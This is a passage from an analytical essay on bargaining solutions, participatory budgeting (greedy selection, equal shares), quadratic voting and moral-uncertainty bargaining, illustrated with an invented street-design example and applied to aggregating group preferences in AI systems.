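With the second default and equal groups, changing the formula moves the share of streets with ramps between 50% and 75%, while changing the default and the weights moves it between 31% and 100%. In this example, a planner who argues only about which bargaining formula is fairest overlooks the default and the weights, which affect the result more.

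### Power, threats and refusals

The second default is worse for the wheelchair user because the groups have unequal fallbacks, and the group that would do better without an agreement can hold out for more. With equal groups and many streets, it cuts the wheelchair user's utility from 7 to 5 and raises each majority resident's from 5 to 6. In a city where the majority already has pleasant streets, using the existing situation as the default would build the majority's advantage into the result.

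Richard Braithwaite analysed a similar imbalance in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two people, Luke and Matthew, who compete for a resource. If Luke has it, their utilities are (1, 2/9), and if Matthew has it, they are (1/2, 1). If both claim it, they get (0, 1/9), which is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. With that conflict as the default, the Nash solution gives Matthew the resource 13 times out of 14, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution 7 times out of 11. If the default were instead that neither claimed it, with utilities of (1/6, 0), the Nash solution would give it to Matthew about 69% of the time.

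A party can also try to change the default. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to cases where threats matter. In the street example, suppose the seniors announce that if talks fail they will buy ramps instead of benches, while the majority still buys trees. The default becomes (4, 3, 6). Nash's rule with equal groups then builds ACD on every street, and the seniors get 7 instead of 6.67. The formula gives them this gain even though carrying out the threat would cut their own default utility from 6 to 3, so the majority might reasonably not believe them. This threat also helps the wheelchair user, but the formula would reward a spiteful threat in the same way.

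Patience and caution affect bargaining power as well. In a standard model, two parties take turns making offers while delay reduces what they can share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that patience gives a party power in this model, and that the result approaches Nash's solution as both parties become very patient. A person who can't leave the house without a ramp is probably less patient than someone who would like a terrace. In another example from the same work, two parties divide a pie. One values a share x at x, and the other values the remainder at √(1 − x). The second party cares most about getting at least something, as a poor person might. Nash's rule gives that party only a third of the pie, while the other two rules give it about 38%.

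If everyone has a veto, a holdout can block an agreement. For example, if the existing street is the default, an eleventh user who likes the street as it is and would lose a hundredth of a unit from any change would reject every package. The city could compensate the holdout or require less than unanimity, but without unanimity, some people may end up worse off than under the default and so have no reason to take part.

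People who aren't on the list of parties have no influence. If the city negotiates only with the majority residents and the seniors, counts the two groups equally, and starts from an unbuilt street, Nash's rule picks ABC by 48 to 35. A representative could speak for absent or future users, but someone would have to appoint one.

If every group counts equally, the majority again has a reason to split into several groups. Fixed weights prevent this, because a group with weight 6 has the same effect on the product as three groups with the same utilities and weight 2 each. But if the weights follow headcount, the majority has 60% of the influence. The city still has to decide which groups deserve separate representation and how much each should count.

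The main reply to the objections about power is that a planner can choose a fair default instead of using the actual fallback. Suppose the law guarantees ramps and nothing else. The default is then (0, 1, 6), and the wheelchair user can refuse ABC. The gains from ACD are (5, 6, 1), and Nash's rule selects ACD on one street or many, whether it weights groups equally or by size. In this example, a guaranteed right helps the wheelchair user more than a favourable way of counting the parties does.

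Justifying this guarantee still requires an argument that bargaining theory doesn't supply. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2006) offers a formal alternative for two parties without a given default. The method chooses the outcome and the reference point together, and extended versions of Nash's four conditions single out one such pair. A planner could use it to avoid choosing a default by hand, but the parties may not see why they should accept a reference point that neither would actually face.

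### Bargaining between moral theories

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the Nash solution to one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the bargaining parties, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The usual alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means rating each option under every theory, averaging the ratings using the same weights, and choosing the option with the highest average. Unlike the Nash solution, this requires a common scale for the different theories.

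Moral theories don't literally negotiate, so there is no real outcome that would follow if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several defaults to use instead, including doing nothing, the worst available result for each theory, and a "random dictator", where a theory chosen at random, with chances equal to the weights, picks its favourite option.

In the street example, a random dictator default with equal groups would give ABC a one-third chance and ACD a two-thirds chance, if the wheelchair user picks ACD over the equally good BCD. The expected utilities are (6, 6.67, 5), the same as in the Nash solution when groups spend their shares. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a general version of this result for two parties and two options. If each party's default is the option it likes less, Nash's rule gives each option a probability equal to the weight of the party that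 prefers it. On the street, two of the three groups prefer ramps to terraces, so ramps get a probability of two thirds. If groups are weighted by size, ramps get 40%, because four of the ten users prefer them.

If the default is the random-dictator lottery, bargaining can't improve on it in the street example. With many streets, any other mixture of packages that helps one group hurts another. With one street, no single package gives all three groups at least as much as they can expect on average from the lottery.

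Each party's worst available result is also a fragile default. For the four candidate packages, this default is (4, 3, 1). Only ACD gives every group a gain over it, so Nash's rule picks ACD for any positive weights. Removing BCD, which no group prefers to ACD, raises the majority's worst result to 5. ACD then gives the majority no gain, and every remaining package leaves one group without a gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn about this effect and suggest calculating the default only from efficient options.

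They also show that the result can depend on whether a person makes decisions one at a time or all at once. In their example, a person has two choices to make: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Two equally likely theories disagree on both choices, but the first gives most weight to the donation and the second to the killing. If the choices are made separately, Nash's rule settles each by a coin toss, and each theory's expected utility is 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If they are made together, the agreement can follow each theory on the choice to which it gives more weight, and each theory's utility is 9.

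*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a related result. Two parties who divide a single bundled issue each get half of what they want. If the bundle turns out to have two parts, and each party cares only about a different part, the Nash solution can give both everything they want.

For a city, this is a reason to negotiate over many streets and services together. It is also a problem for bargaining theory, which needs a rule for grouping decisions because its formula gives different answers depending on the grouping. Deciding everything at once is impractical, and any smaller grouping looks arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem as long as each moral theory values the issues independently.

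Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that Nash's rule gives the same rank to two plans that people usually distinguish. Splitting a budget between two causes can give each theory the same expected utility as tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. In the street example, the rule ranks building ramps on two thirds of the streets equally with a two-thirds chance of ramps on all of them and a one-third chance of none.

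They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The problems with grouping and lotteries apply equally to bargaining between people. But people, unlike theories, often have real fallbacks and can refuse an agreement, so this conclusion doesn't settle whether a city should bargain.

### A proposal for advanced AI

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, applies similar ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He suggests deep democracy as the next-best option for people who can't align AGI to their own values or think doing so would be wrong. The system would follow a process that responds to everything each person values, taking into account how many people care about something and how much. A 51% majority couldn't simply override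 everyone else, and unusual values would keep some place in the future. He cites bargaining theory and quadratic voting, a system in which each extra vote on an issue uses more of a voter's budget than the last, as ways to pursue this ideal.

In the discussion that followed, he favoured something like the Nash solution, in which people rate outcomes and the system chooses the one whose ratings have the highest product. Whether such a rule protects unusual values depends on the details. On a single street, starting from nothing and weighting groups by size, Nash's rule chooses ABC, which gives the wheelchair user benches but no ramps. They do better if the city can mix designs across streets, but only about 31% of the streets then have ramps.

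Critics focused on the default, the outcome from which gains are measured. One gave an example with two worldviews, where option A offers gains of (2, 10) over the present situation and option B offers (4, 6). The products are 20 and 24, so B wins. Suppose the default is instead the worst possible outcome, which is 10,000 units below the present for the first worldview and 2 units below for the second. The same two options then offer gains of (10,002, 12) and (10,004, 8), and A wins by about 120,000 to 80,000.

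Researchers who had built Nash bargaining into a tool for dividing a budget between worldviews also had trouble choosing a default. When the default let each worldview spend its own share, every worldview usually preferred it to any compromise. A neutral default of zero produced compromises, but many worldviews would have preferred their share of the money. In reply, John agreed that defaults are a problem, especially with many people and many issues, and expected that making the method workable would mean sacrificing some person or some requirement.

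Other critics thought the proposal was too vague, since nearly everyone would endorse a system that responds to everyone's values until somebody specifies the trade-offs. They also doubted that anyone would be in a position to adopt it. Companies sell many specialised versions of their models, mostly to carry out particular instructions, and customers might not want a model that puts a broad moral compromise first. One critic suggested relying more on trade, which already lets people exchange what they value less for what they value more, with redistribution to keep the wealthy from dominating. The vagueness objection is hard to answer without specifying a default and a list of parties, and the street example shows how much the outcome depends on both.

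### Whether this is still a single score

Once the default and the weights are fixed, taking logarithms turns the Nash product into a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, which a developer can use as a training objective. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the three bargaining solutions as ways of reducing several objectives to one number, measured from a reference point that designers usually leave implicit. Cai and colleagues list a training method called Pessimistic Nash Bargaining among the approaches that don't model the parties as strategic players, so the groups in it have utilities but don't negotiate.

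*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) shows how close the two approaches are. It treats the groups served by a single prediction model as bargaining parties. A group's utility is higher when the model's error for that group is lower. Its default is the error of a crude baseline, such as guessing the average for everyone, and its best possible outcome is the error of a model fitted to that group alone. Under this setup, several existing training methods are bargaining solutions. For example, maximising the smallest reduction in error is the egalitarian solution, and minimising the largest regret corresponds to a rule called equal loss.

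Han and colleagues' method follows Kalai and Smorodinsky. It measures each group's improvement as a fraction of the most that group could get, then makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. In one test, they predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement, but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline by 74% of that group's possible improvement. Han and colleagues' method gave each group 57% of its possible improvement.

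Whether this is an improvement depends on whether units of accuracy are comparable across groups. If white workers could gain 1 unit of accuracy and non-white workers 10, the new method gives the first group about 1.3 units more and the second 2.5 fewer. Someone who thinks that a unit of error matters equally for everyone could prefer minimising regret. Han and colleagues argue that such units aren't comparable when one group is much harder to predict. In their data, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other in 26% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor.

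Their method also guarantees that no group does worse than under the baseline, if the baseline is one of the models it can choose. This guarantee, which neither minimising regret nor maximising the sum provides, is the main thing that bargaining adds to a score. But a group that the baseline serves badly can still be served badly afterwards. The proofs also rely on assumptions that hold for simple models but may fail for very large ones, such as language models.

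Nash's rule can rank a lottery above both of its possible results, which a sum of expected utilities never does. For example, it prefers a mixture of ABC and ACD to either package alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this violates an axiom of expected utility theory, which Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities relies on. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) likewise finds that neither the Nash solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's is consistent with its condition for rational group preferences. This counts against bargaining for someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises, but someone who prefers a fair draw to fixing the loser in advance may see it as an advantage.

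In *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Nakada (2025) argues that conflicts between values such as efficiency and equity often can't be reduced to one objective function, and proposes rules that return a set of acceptable outcomes instead of just one. The parties would still have to choose from the set.

A Nash outcome can arise without negotiation. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies a generative model that developers repeatedly retrain on its own outputs, after groups with different preferences have selected the ones they like. When the groups' favourite outputs are far enough apart, the model ends up producing each group's favourites in proportion to that group's weight. This mixture maximises the weighted Nash product.

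So the formula alone doesn't give people a say. A developer who computes the Nash solution from estimated utilities is still maximising a score, using a default that the developer chose. Bargaining becomes a real alternative to a single score when the parties can correct the estimates, propose other packages and reject the result. For example, the wheelchair user must be able to stop ABC, so the city has to commit in advance not to build it without that person's agreement.

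## What does a fixed budget add?

If the city asked about the four street measures one at a time, no one would use a right to refuse, because none of the measures harms anyone. Everyone gains from the benches, nine people gain from the trees, six from the terraces and four from the ramps, and the rest are indifferent. The conflict exists only because the four measures cost 13 and the city has 10. Once people know the prices, asking for terraces means giving up trees, benches or ramps.

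The size of the budget is also a decision. With 3 more units, the city could build every project, and stakeholders would not need to argue over which ones to choose.

A shared budget is the money or effort available to carry out the measures, so it limits which packages of measures are possible. People can also each have a personal budget of votes or points to use to influence the decision, which makes them show what they care about most. A procedure can use either kind of budget alone, or divide the shared money into personal budgets.

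### Trades across measures

Suppose the same ten people also use a second street, and each street has 3 units left to spend on either terraces or ramps. The numbers for the second street are also invented.

| Utility per person | First street | Second street |
|---|---|---|
| Terraces, each M | 3 | 5 |
| Ramps, each S | 1 | 0 |
| Ramps, W | 6 | 1 |

If the city tosses a coin for each street, each majority resident can expect 4 in total, each senior 0.5 and the wheelchair user 3.5. If the residents instead agree to build ramps on the first street and terraces on the second, they get 5, 1 and 6. Everyone does better because each side gives up the street it cares less about. A city that settles one street at a time can't offer this deal, because on either street alone, one side can gain only if the other loses.

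The deal depends on the coin toss, because under majority voting both streets would get terraces, and the majority residents would each get 8 and have no reason to trade. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) similarly criticize one person, one vote for preventing people from giving up influence on some issues to gain more on others. Personal budgets give a minority something to trade with.

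### Greedy selection and equal shares

In participatory budgeting, which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. According to *Participatory Budgeting* (2023), the vast majority of cities that use it choose the winners by greedy selection, which considers projects from most to least supported and funds each one that fits the remaining budget. In the street example, total utility is 30 for trees, 19 for benches, 18 for terraces and 9 for ramps, so greedy selection buys ABC. Ranking the measures by utility per unit of cost gives the same order.

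*Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) describes an imaginary city of four districts whose residents vote only for local projects. If the city funds the projects with the most votes, the most populous district's projects take the whole budget, and the 280,000 people in the other three districts get nothing. Many cities avoid this by giving each district its own budget, but then parents or cyclists who live all over the city can't combine their votes.

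Their solution, now called the method of equal shares, divides the money among people instead of districts:

1. Give everyone an equal part of the budget.
2. For each measure, look for a price per unit of utility, ρ, at which its supporters can cover the cost. A person with utility u pays ρ × u, or all their remaining money if that is less.
3. Buy the measure with the lowest ρ and take the payments from its supporters.
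4. Repeat until no measure's supporters can afford it.

*Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* gives an example with eleven voters and a budget of €1,100, in which every vote counts the same. Seven people want a €700 bike path, and six of them also want a €400 outdoor gym. Greedy selection funds both, which uses the whole budget. Under equal shares, each voter gets €100 to spend. The bike path uses up its supporters' money, so nobody can pay for the gym. The other four voters still have €400, which pays for the playground and the children's library they voted for.

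On the street, each person starts with 1 unit. Trees have the lowest price, 4/30 or about 0.13 per unit of utility, so each majority resident pays 0.53 and each senior pays 0.27. This leaves the majority residents with 2.8 in total, too little for terraces. Benches come next at 3/19, or about 0.16 per unit of utility.

| Money left | Each M | Each S | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
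| After trees | 0.47 | 0.73 | 1 |
| After benches | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The majority residents now have 1.85 in total, and the people who want ramps have 1.15. Terraces and ramps cost 3 each, so the method stops with 3 units unspent.

Equal shares often leaves money unspent. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) finds that, on its own, it spends an average of only 45% of the budget in real elections. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* reports that it spends 60–70% in Warsaw, and explains that many people vote for only a few projects, so their share of the budget goes unspent if those projects lose.

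The standard remedy is to rerun the method as if everyone had a little more money, raising the amount until no more projects fit. In the street example, the terraces become affordable when each person has about 1.19, while the ramps would need about 1.46, so the city builds ABC and the wheelchair user again gets a utility of 1. Spending the leftover money on the most popular remaining measure also buys the terraces.

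A less common completion would buy the ramps. It assumes everyone gets a tiny utility from every measure, so people may pay for things they don't want. Either purchase would take everyone's remaining money. Terraces would take 0.84 from the wheelchair user, who gets almost nothing from them, while ramps would take 0.31 from each majority resident. The method picks ramps because it minimises the highest price anyone pays per unit of utility. In this example, the choice of completion, a technical setting few residents would ever hear about, decides whether the street gets ramps.

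### Proportional influence and the worst-off

The method works as designed when it leaves out the ramps, because it aims at proportionality. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) describes this as letting each group decide how to spend a share of the budget roughly proportional to its size. The wheelchair user is a tenth of the population, so their share is a tenth of the budget, which pays for only a third of the ramps. The seniors could cover the rest, but they prefer to spend their share on benches.

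A demanding version of proportionality, called the core, requires that no group can take its share of the budget and buy something that all its members prefer. This rules out ABD, because the seniors could spend their 3 units on benches and get 4 each instead of 3. It also rules out BCD, because the majority residents and seniors could pool their 9 units to buy trees and benches, which would make them all better off. But it allows both ABC and ACD, so it doesn't settle the choice that matters most to the wheelchair user.

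Peters and colleagues show that in some elections no outcome meets this standard. Equal shares has a weaker guarantee. If the members of a group agree on a set of projects that their share of the budget could pay for, at least one member gets as much value as the group agreed those projects had, or falls short by at most one project. The other members may get less, and the guarantee doesn't cover a group whose share can't pay for the projects it needs.

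The result of equal shares therefore depends on the price of ramps. If ramps cost 1.8 instead of 3, equal shares with the standard completion would choose ACD, while greedy selection would still choose ABC. Proportionality can protect a small group whose needs are cheap, but a ramp costs the same whether one person needs it or twenty, so a small group's share may not cover it.

A city that regards access as a right could pay for the ramps first and let people vote on how to spend the other 7 units. The city would then buy trees and benches under either greedy selection or equal shares.

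### Results from three cities

Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland used equal shares in 2023. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with what greedy selection would have chosen from the same votes.

| Town | Winners, equal shares | Winners, greedy | Support for a popular loser | Its cost, as share of budget |
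|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieliczka | 30 of 64 | 23 | 8.9% | 10% |
| Aarau | 17 of 33 | 7 | 33.6% | 40% |
| Świecie | 17 of 22 | 9 | 24.4% | 36.6% |

In each town, one of the three most popular projects went unfunded under equal shares. In Aarau, it was a "wild bees' paradise". A third of the voters wanted it, but it would have cost two fifths of the budget, so they couldn't have paid for it even with their entire starting shares.

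Counting funded projects makes equal shares look better than it is, because the method favours cheap projects and more of them fit within the budget. A better measure is how many voters got none of the projects they voted for. In Wieliczka, this was 18% of the 6,586 voters under equal shares, compared with 28% under greedy selection, according to Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*. The average voter got 1.61 of their chosen projects under equal shares, compared with 1.47 under greedy selection. Several of the analysts helped develop equal shares.

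In Wieliczka, about half the voters chose only one project, and the completion step had to raise each person's share from 151 to 313 złoty. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* warns that a big increase leaves some voters with a lot of unspent money and therefore less influence than others. It suggests asking people to vote for several projects, as Aarau did by having voters spread ten points over at least three.

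Funding something for more people can leave less money for what the average person wants. *Higher and more equal voter satisfaction* reports simulations using votes from Warsaw in which more voters got at least one project they supported, but slightly less of the money went to projects the average voter had chosen.

In Aarau, Pournaras and colleagues surveyed voters before and after the vote. The share who preferred equal shares to greedy selection rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who thought equal shares was fairer rose from 45% to 89%. Most of the shift came from seeing the different results, and an explanation of the method added only about 5 percentage points. Only 53% said they understood how the method picks winners, and 41% thought it fair that popular projects find it harder to get funding. The evidence from these towns shows that residents can accept a proportional rule they don't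 fully understand, but not how the rule treats someone with a rare and expensive need.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting gives each person a budget of credits to spend on votes. Votes on an issue use credits equal to the square of their number, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 in total and three use 9.

Lalley and Weyl explain why v votes should cost v² credits. Suppose a voter gains u if their side wins and thinks that each extra vote has a probability p of deciding the result. If v votes cost v^a credits, the voter buys votes until the expected benefit of another vote, p × u, equals its price, a × v^(a−1). With a = 2, this gives v = p × u / 2, so someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If a is close to 1, people with slightly stronger preferences buy vastly more votes, and the voter with the strongest preference decides the result. If a is very large, everyone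 buys about one vote, as in an ordinary election. The proof assumes that everyone agrees on p and that credits are useful enough in later votes that people don't waste them.

When it works as intended, quadratic voting finds the option with the highest total utility. In a vote on the street's last 3 units, the six majority residents would buy 18 votes for terraces for every 9 that the seniors and wheelchair user bought for ramps, so terraces would win.

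Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, study a version in which everyone gets the same number of credits, which can be used only in one election. They prove that an option can lose even if half the voters rank it first, which is all they mean by calling this version safe from the tyranny of the majority. In the street example, suppose everyone spends 100 credits on the four measures, buying votes in proportion to their utilities. Trees get about 60 votes, benches 40, terraces 35 and ramps 16. Funding them in that order again gives ABC.

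Legislators in Colorado tried the method in 2019. BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that 41 Democratic lawmakers each received 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills, and that a bill on equal pay for women came out well ahead. *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, by RadicalxChange, which promotes the method and helped run the polls, says that an earlier system giving each lawmaker 15 votes had left a "big blob" of bills with similar support. The new polls produced a clearer order, but party leaders could override it. In January 2024 a judge ruled that the anonymous polls broke the state's open-meetings law.

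The best evidence on minorities comes from *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017), in which 647 Californians were asked about four ballot proposals. Participants divided 100 points among the proposals by how much each mattered to them. Half then used a simplified form of quadratic voting, and the others used storable votes, which gave each person one extra vote to add to any proposal. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey) had earlier found in the laboratory that people use such votes where they care more.

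Neither quadratic voting nor storable votes changed the result on any of the four proposals. Casella and Sanchez therefore drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group of participants. A minority won at least one proposal in 30% of the simulations with quadratic voting and 35% with storable votes. They measured success on a scale from 0% for random decisions to 100% for always choosing the side with more points. Quadratic voting scored 98%, compared with 94% for majority voting in the same group. Storable votes scored 85%, compared with 71%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When a minority did win, total welfare fell in 31% of the simulations with quadratic voting and 11% of those with storable votes.

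### Resource shares for moral views

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) applies proportional shares to bargaining between moral theories. A person who is unsure which theory is right divides their money among the theories according to how probable they think each one is. An imagined representative of each theory then spends its share. The representatives can also make deals with each other, and if they reach no deal, each spends its own share.

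In one case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn equally between a theory on which it is better for more people to exist and one on which it is better for fewer to exist. If she splits her money between the charities that rank highest under each theory, half pays for fertility treatment, half pays for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that spending all the money scores 10 under a theory if it goes to that theory's top charity, −10 if it goes to the opposing charity, and 3 if it goes to nets. Splitting the money scores 0 under each theory and buying nets scores 3, so the theories' representatives agree on nets.

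Since this approach also uses the Nash solution, a theory on which the stakes are enormous gets no extra money for that reason. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives the example of someone with almost no belief in a religion on which a donation could save a soul from eternal damnation. If that person maximises expected choiceworthiness, the religion can get all their money, whereas with resource shares it gets only a tiny part.

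But a high-stakes theory may be right. Suppose someone has 60% confidence in a theory that favours deworming children and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens, and each theory rates its own cause as five times better. If the two scales are comparable, giving all the money to deworming has a higher expected value than splitting it. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that comparisons between the theories' scales are doubtful, and that people should look for a compromise between theories rather than maximize expected value.

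Choices that can't be split are harder. If someone has 10% confidence in a theory that tells them to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, they must still either push him or not. One solution is a random-dictator lottery, which gives the theory a 10% chance of determining the choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. The alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery. On a single street, with groups weighted by size, that would mean choosing terraces every time.

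Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection about how to group decisions applies here too. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the relevant options are the plans a person can decide on now. A city council could likewise consider together everything it can decide at one meeting, though whoever sets the agenda would have considerable power.

Very unequal shares also leave little room for deals among people. Plant notes that an agent representing a theory with £1,000 may prefer to ignore an opponent with £1 rather than compromise. The wheelchair user has a similar problem on one street. But thirty wheelchair users across thirty such streets would have 30 units between them, enough for ramps on ten streets without anyone else's help.

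### Exaggeration and free-riding

If a city adds up the utilities people report, people can gain by exaggerating. The wheelchair user could claim that ramps are worth 16 instead of 6. That would raise the ramps' total to 19, above the 18 for terraces, and the city, selecting greedily, would buy ACD. The majority residents could respond by exaggerating too. Capping the scale stops the escalation, but everyone then has a reason to give the maximum to whatever they want, and the ratings no longer show how strong people's preferences are.

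Under equal shares, the same exaggeration has no effect. However much the wheelchair user claims to want the ramps, they can pay at most 1 unit, and the seniors would still have to pay 2.

However, the seniors can gain by understating how much they value the trees. Suppose they all report a value of 0.1 instead of 2. The majority residents still buy the trees but now pay nearly the whole cost, so the seniors keep more of their money. When the city raises everyone's share to complete the result, the ramps become affordable at a share of about 1.28, before the terraces at about 1.32. The city builds ACD, and each senior gets 7 instead of 6. This lie also helps the wheelchair user, but free-riding could just as easily hurt a minority. Lying is also risky for the seniors, because they have to predict that the trees will be funded without their support.

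Under quadratic voting, each extra vote costs more credits than the last, which discourages exaggeration, but people can get around this by colluding. Six votes for ramps cost one person 36 credits, but cost four people who cast 1.5 votes each only 9 in total. Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the method's most worrying flaw. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) points out that people who can trade votes secretly avoid the rising cost altogether.

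Equal personal budgets limit honest claims as much as false ones. If ramps really were worth 60 to the wheelchair user, ACD would have the highest total utility. But with 100 credits, the wheelchair user could cast at most 10 votes for ramps, barely more than the 9.9 they would cast if ramps were worth 6. Under equal shares, they would still have only 1 unit to spend. Since neither method distinguishes great need from exaggeration, that need has to be established in another way, for instance by evidence that a person can't leave their house.

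### What a budget could mean for an AI model

A model has limits that could serve as a fixed budget, as money does for the city, and the simplest is response length. Suppose a chatbot for college applicants has 200 words per answer, and a sentence about the Pell Grant takes 25. If an eighth of the students need the grant, their proportional share is 25 words, which is enough for the sentence. A proportional rule protects the minority here because the information they need is short.

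Training effort, such as hours of annotation, is also easy to divide. But dividing it in proportion to group size may serve small groups badly, because an accurate reward model doesn't take less effort to train when fewer people need it. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, served the film-review minority badly when that group supplied only 1% of the data.

Refusals are harder to budget because different rules can block the same requests. A developer might decide that a model may refuse at most 2% of harmless requests, and let groups propose safety rules within that limit. Two rules that each block 1.5% of harmless requests seem to exceed the limit together, but they may fit if they mostly block the same requests. Greedy selection and equal shares both assume that each measure uses a fixed amount of the budget and that these amounts add up, so the developer would have to test whole packages of rules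 instead.

The same problem arises if the budget is the accuracy a developer will give up to meet groups' demands, as in one simulation of negotiation. An average loss of one percentage point could fall entirely on one group, so the developer would need to measure accuracy for each group before deciding that a package is within the budget.

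## What happened when negotiation was tried?

Researchers have mostly tested negotiation on simulated stakeholders, because bringing together people with conflicting needs takes time and money. A simulation can show how a procedure behaves when its designers already know everyone's preferences, but not whether real stakeholders would accept the result.

### Giving more weight to whoever disagrees

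Mushkani and colleagues, who ran the Montreal study, have published two versions of a method they call negotiative alignment. The earlier version identifies conflicts that persist after discussion, checks whether a design change could ease them, and then adjusts how much each group's ratings count.

The groups' weights start equal and change in rounds, so the first consensus is the plain average of their ratings. In each round, a group's new weight is half its old weight plus half its share of the total distance between the groups' ratings and the consensus. The new weights are then used to calculate a new consensus. In the worked example, six groups give ratings of 3.0, 2.0, 1.7, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.7, so the average is 2.067. The first group is 0.933 away from it, which is half the total distance of 1.867. Its weight rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the consensus rises to 2.224. A second round lowers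 the consensus to 2.204, and further rounds hardly change it.

| Rating | Number of groups | Weight of each at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| 2.0 | 3 | 16.7% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| 1.7 | 2 | 16.7% | 18.2% | 19.6% |

The most satisfied group's weight nearly doubled, while the two least satisfied groups gained about 3 percentage points each. If the aim is to protect people whom a street serves badly, most of the extra weight went to the wrong group. The adjusted score also makes the street look better than the plain average does.

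The rule gives more weight to outliers, whether they do badly or well. In the example of the street with ten users, counting each group once, ABC gives utilities of 8, 6 and 1. The wheelchair user, at 1, is furthest from the average of 5 and gains the most weight, so one round lowers ABC's score from 5 to 4.6. Under BCD, the utilities are 4, 5 and 7. The wheelchair user, at 7, does best but still gains the most weight, which raises BCD's score from 5.3 to 5.5. A planner who cares about the worst-off could count only distances below the consensus. In the Montreal example, one round of that rule would lower the score to about 1.92.

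Giving more weight to distant ratings also rewards exaggeration. If the most satisfied group gave a 4 instead of a 3, the plain average would rise by 0.17, but the score after one round of reweighting would rise by 0.35. An unusual rating may reflect something one group knows about a street that the others don't, but that is a reason to inspect the street rather than to change the weights automatically.

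### Bargaining over packages

The later version replaces reweighting with bargaining. In a pilot, role-played agents represented the groups and, with a mediator's help, negotiated over packages of measures within a budget. Mushkani and colleagues compared the result with the best of the base designs.

| Measure | Best base design | Negotiated package |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 21.10 | 24.55 |
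| Worst-group utility | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| Twentieth-percentile satisfaction | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Gini coefficient (0 means equality) | 0.036 | 0.025 |

All four figures improved. Total utility rose by 16% and worst-group utility by 22%. If the total is a plain sum over groups, there must have been six groups, and their average utility rose from about 3.5 to 4.1. Inequality was already very low, so most of the change was a general rise rather than a transfer from better-off groups to worse-off ones.

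A general rise could also come from having more packages to choose from. Suppose the city in the street example starts with two ready-made designs, ABD and BCD. Both have a total utility of 16 across groups, and their worst-group utilities are 3 and 4 respectively. Negotiators who may combine the measures freely could agree on ACD, which raises the total to 19 and the worst-group utility to 5. A computer that listed every affordable package would also find ACD, without any negotiation.

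No negotiation can reach a higher total than a full search of the same packages using the same utilities. To isolate the effect of bargaining, the pilot would need to compare it with a simple formula choosing from the packages the negotiators had. A comparison with the best base design mixes the effect of bargaining with the effect of having more packages to choose from.

Negotiation can still do better than a search if it reveals something the search didn't include. For example, the wheelchair user might explain that a removable ramp costing 1 unit would be enough, which would change the set of possible packages. Real people can contribute such information. Agents that only act on utilities their designers gave them might combine known measures in ways the designers hadn't thought of, but they can't add new information of this kind.

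### Agreement among twenty parties

Parties can refuse a deal in bargaining, but not when a系统 simply maximises a score. This right becomes harder to honour as the number of parties grows. *Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) simulates twenty stakeholders negotiating a contract for an AI system. The contract sets three figures that system designers almost always choose alone: how large a disparity between groups the system may show, how heavily harm counts, and how much accuracy the developer will give up for fairness.

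Over 150 rounds, the stakeholders never reached an agreement when it had to be unanimous. Unanimity is harder to reach in larger groups. If each of twenty people independently had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, all twenty would accept it only 12% of the time.

The most successful procedure, median-then-Nash, uses medians to narrow the range of terms and then applies Nash bargaining. It produced an agreement in every round and a total satisfaction of 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. With twenty stakeholders, that is an average of about 0.20 each instead of 0.13.

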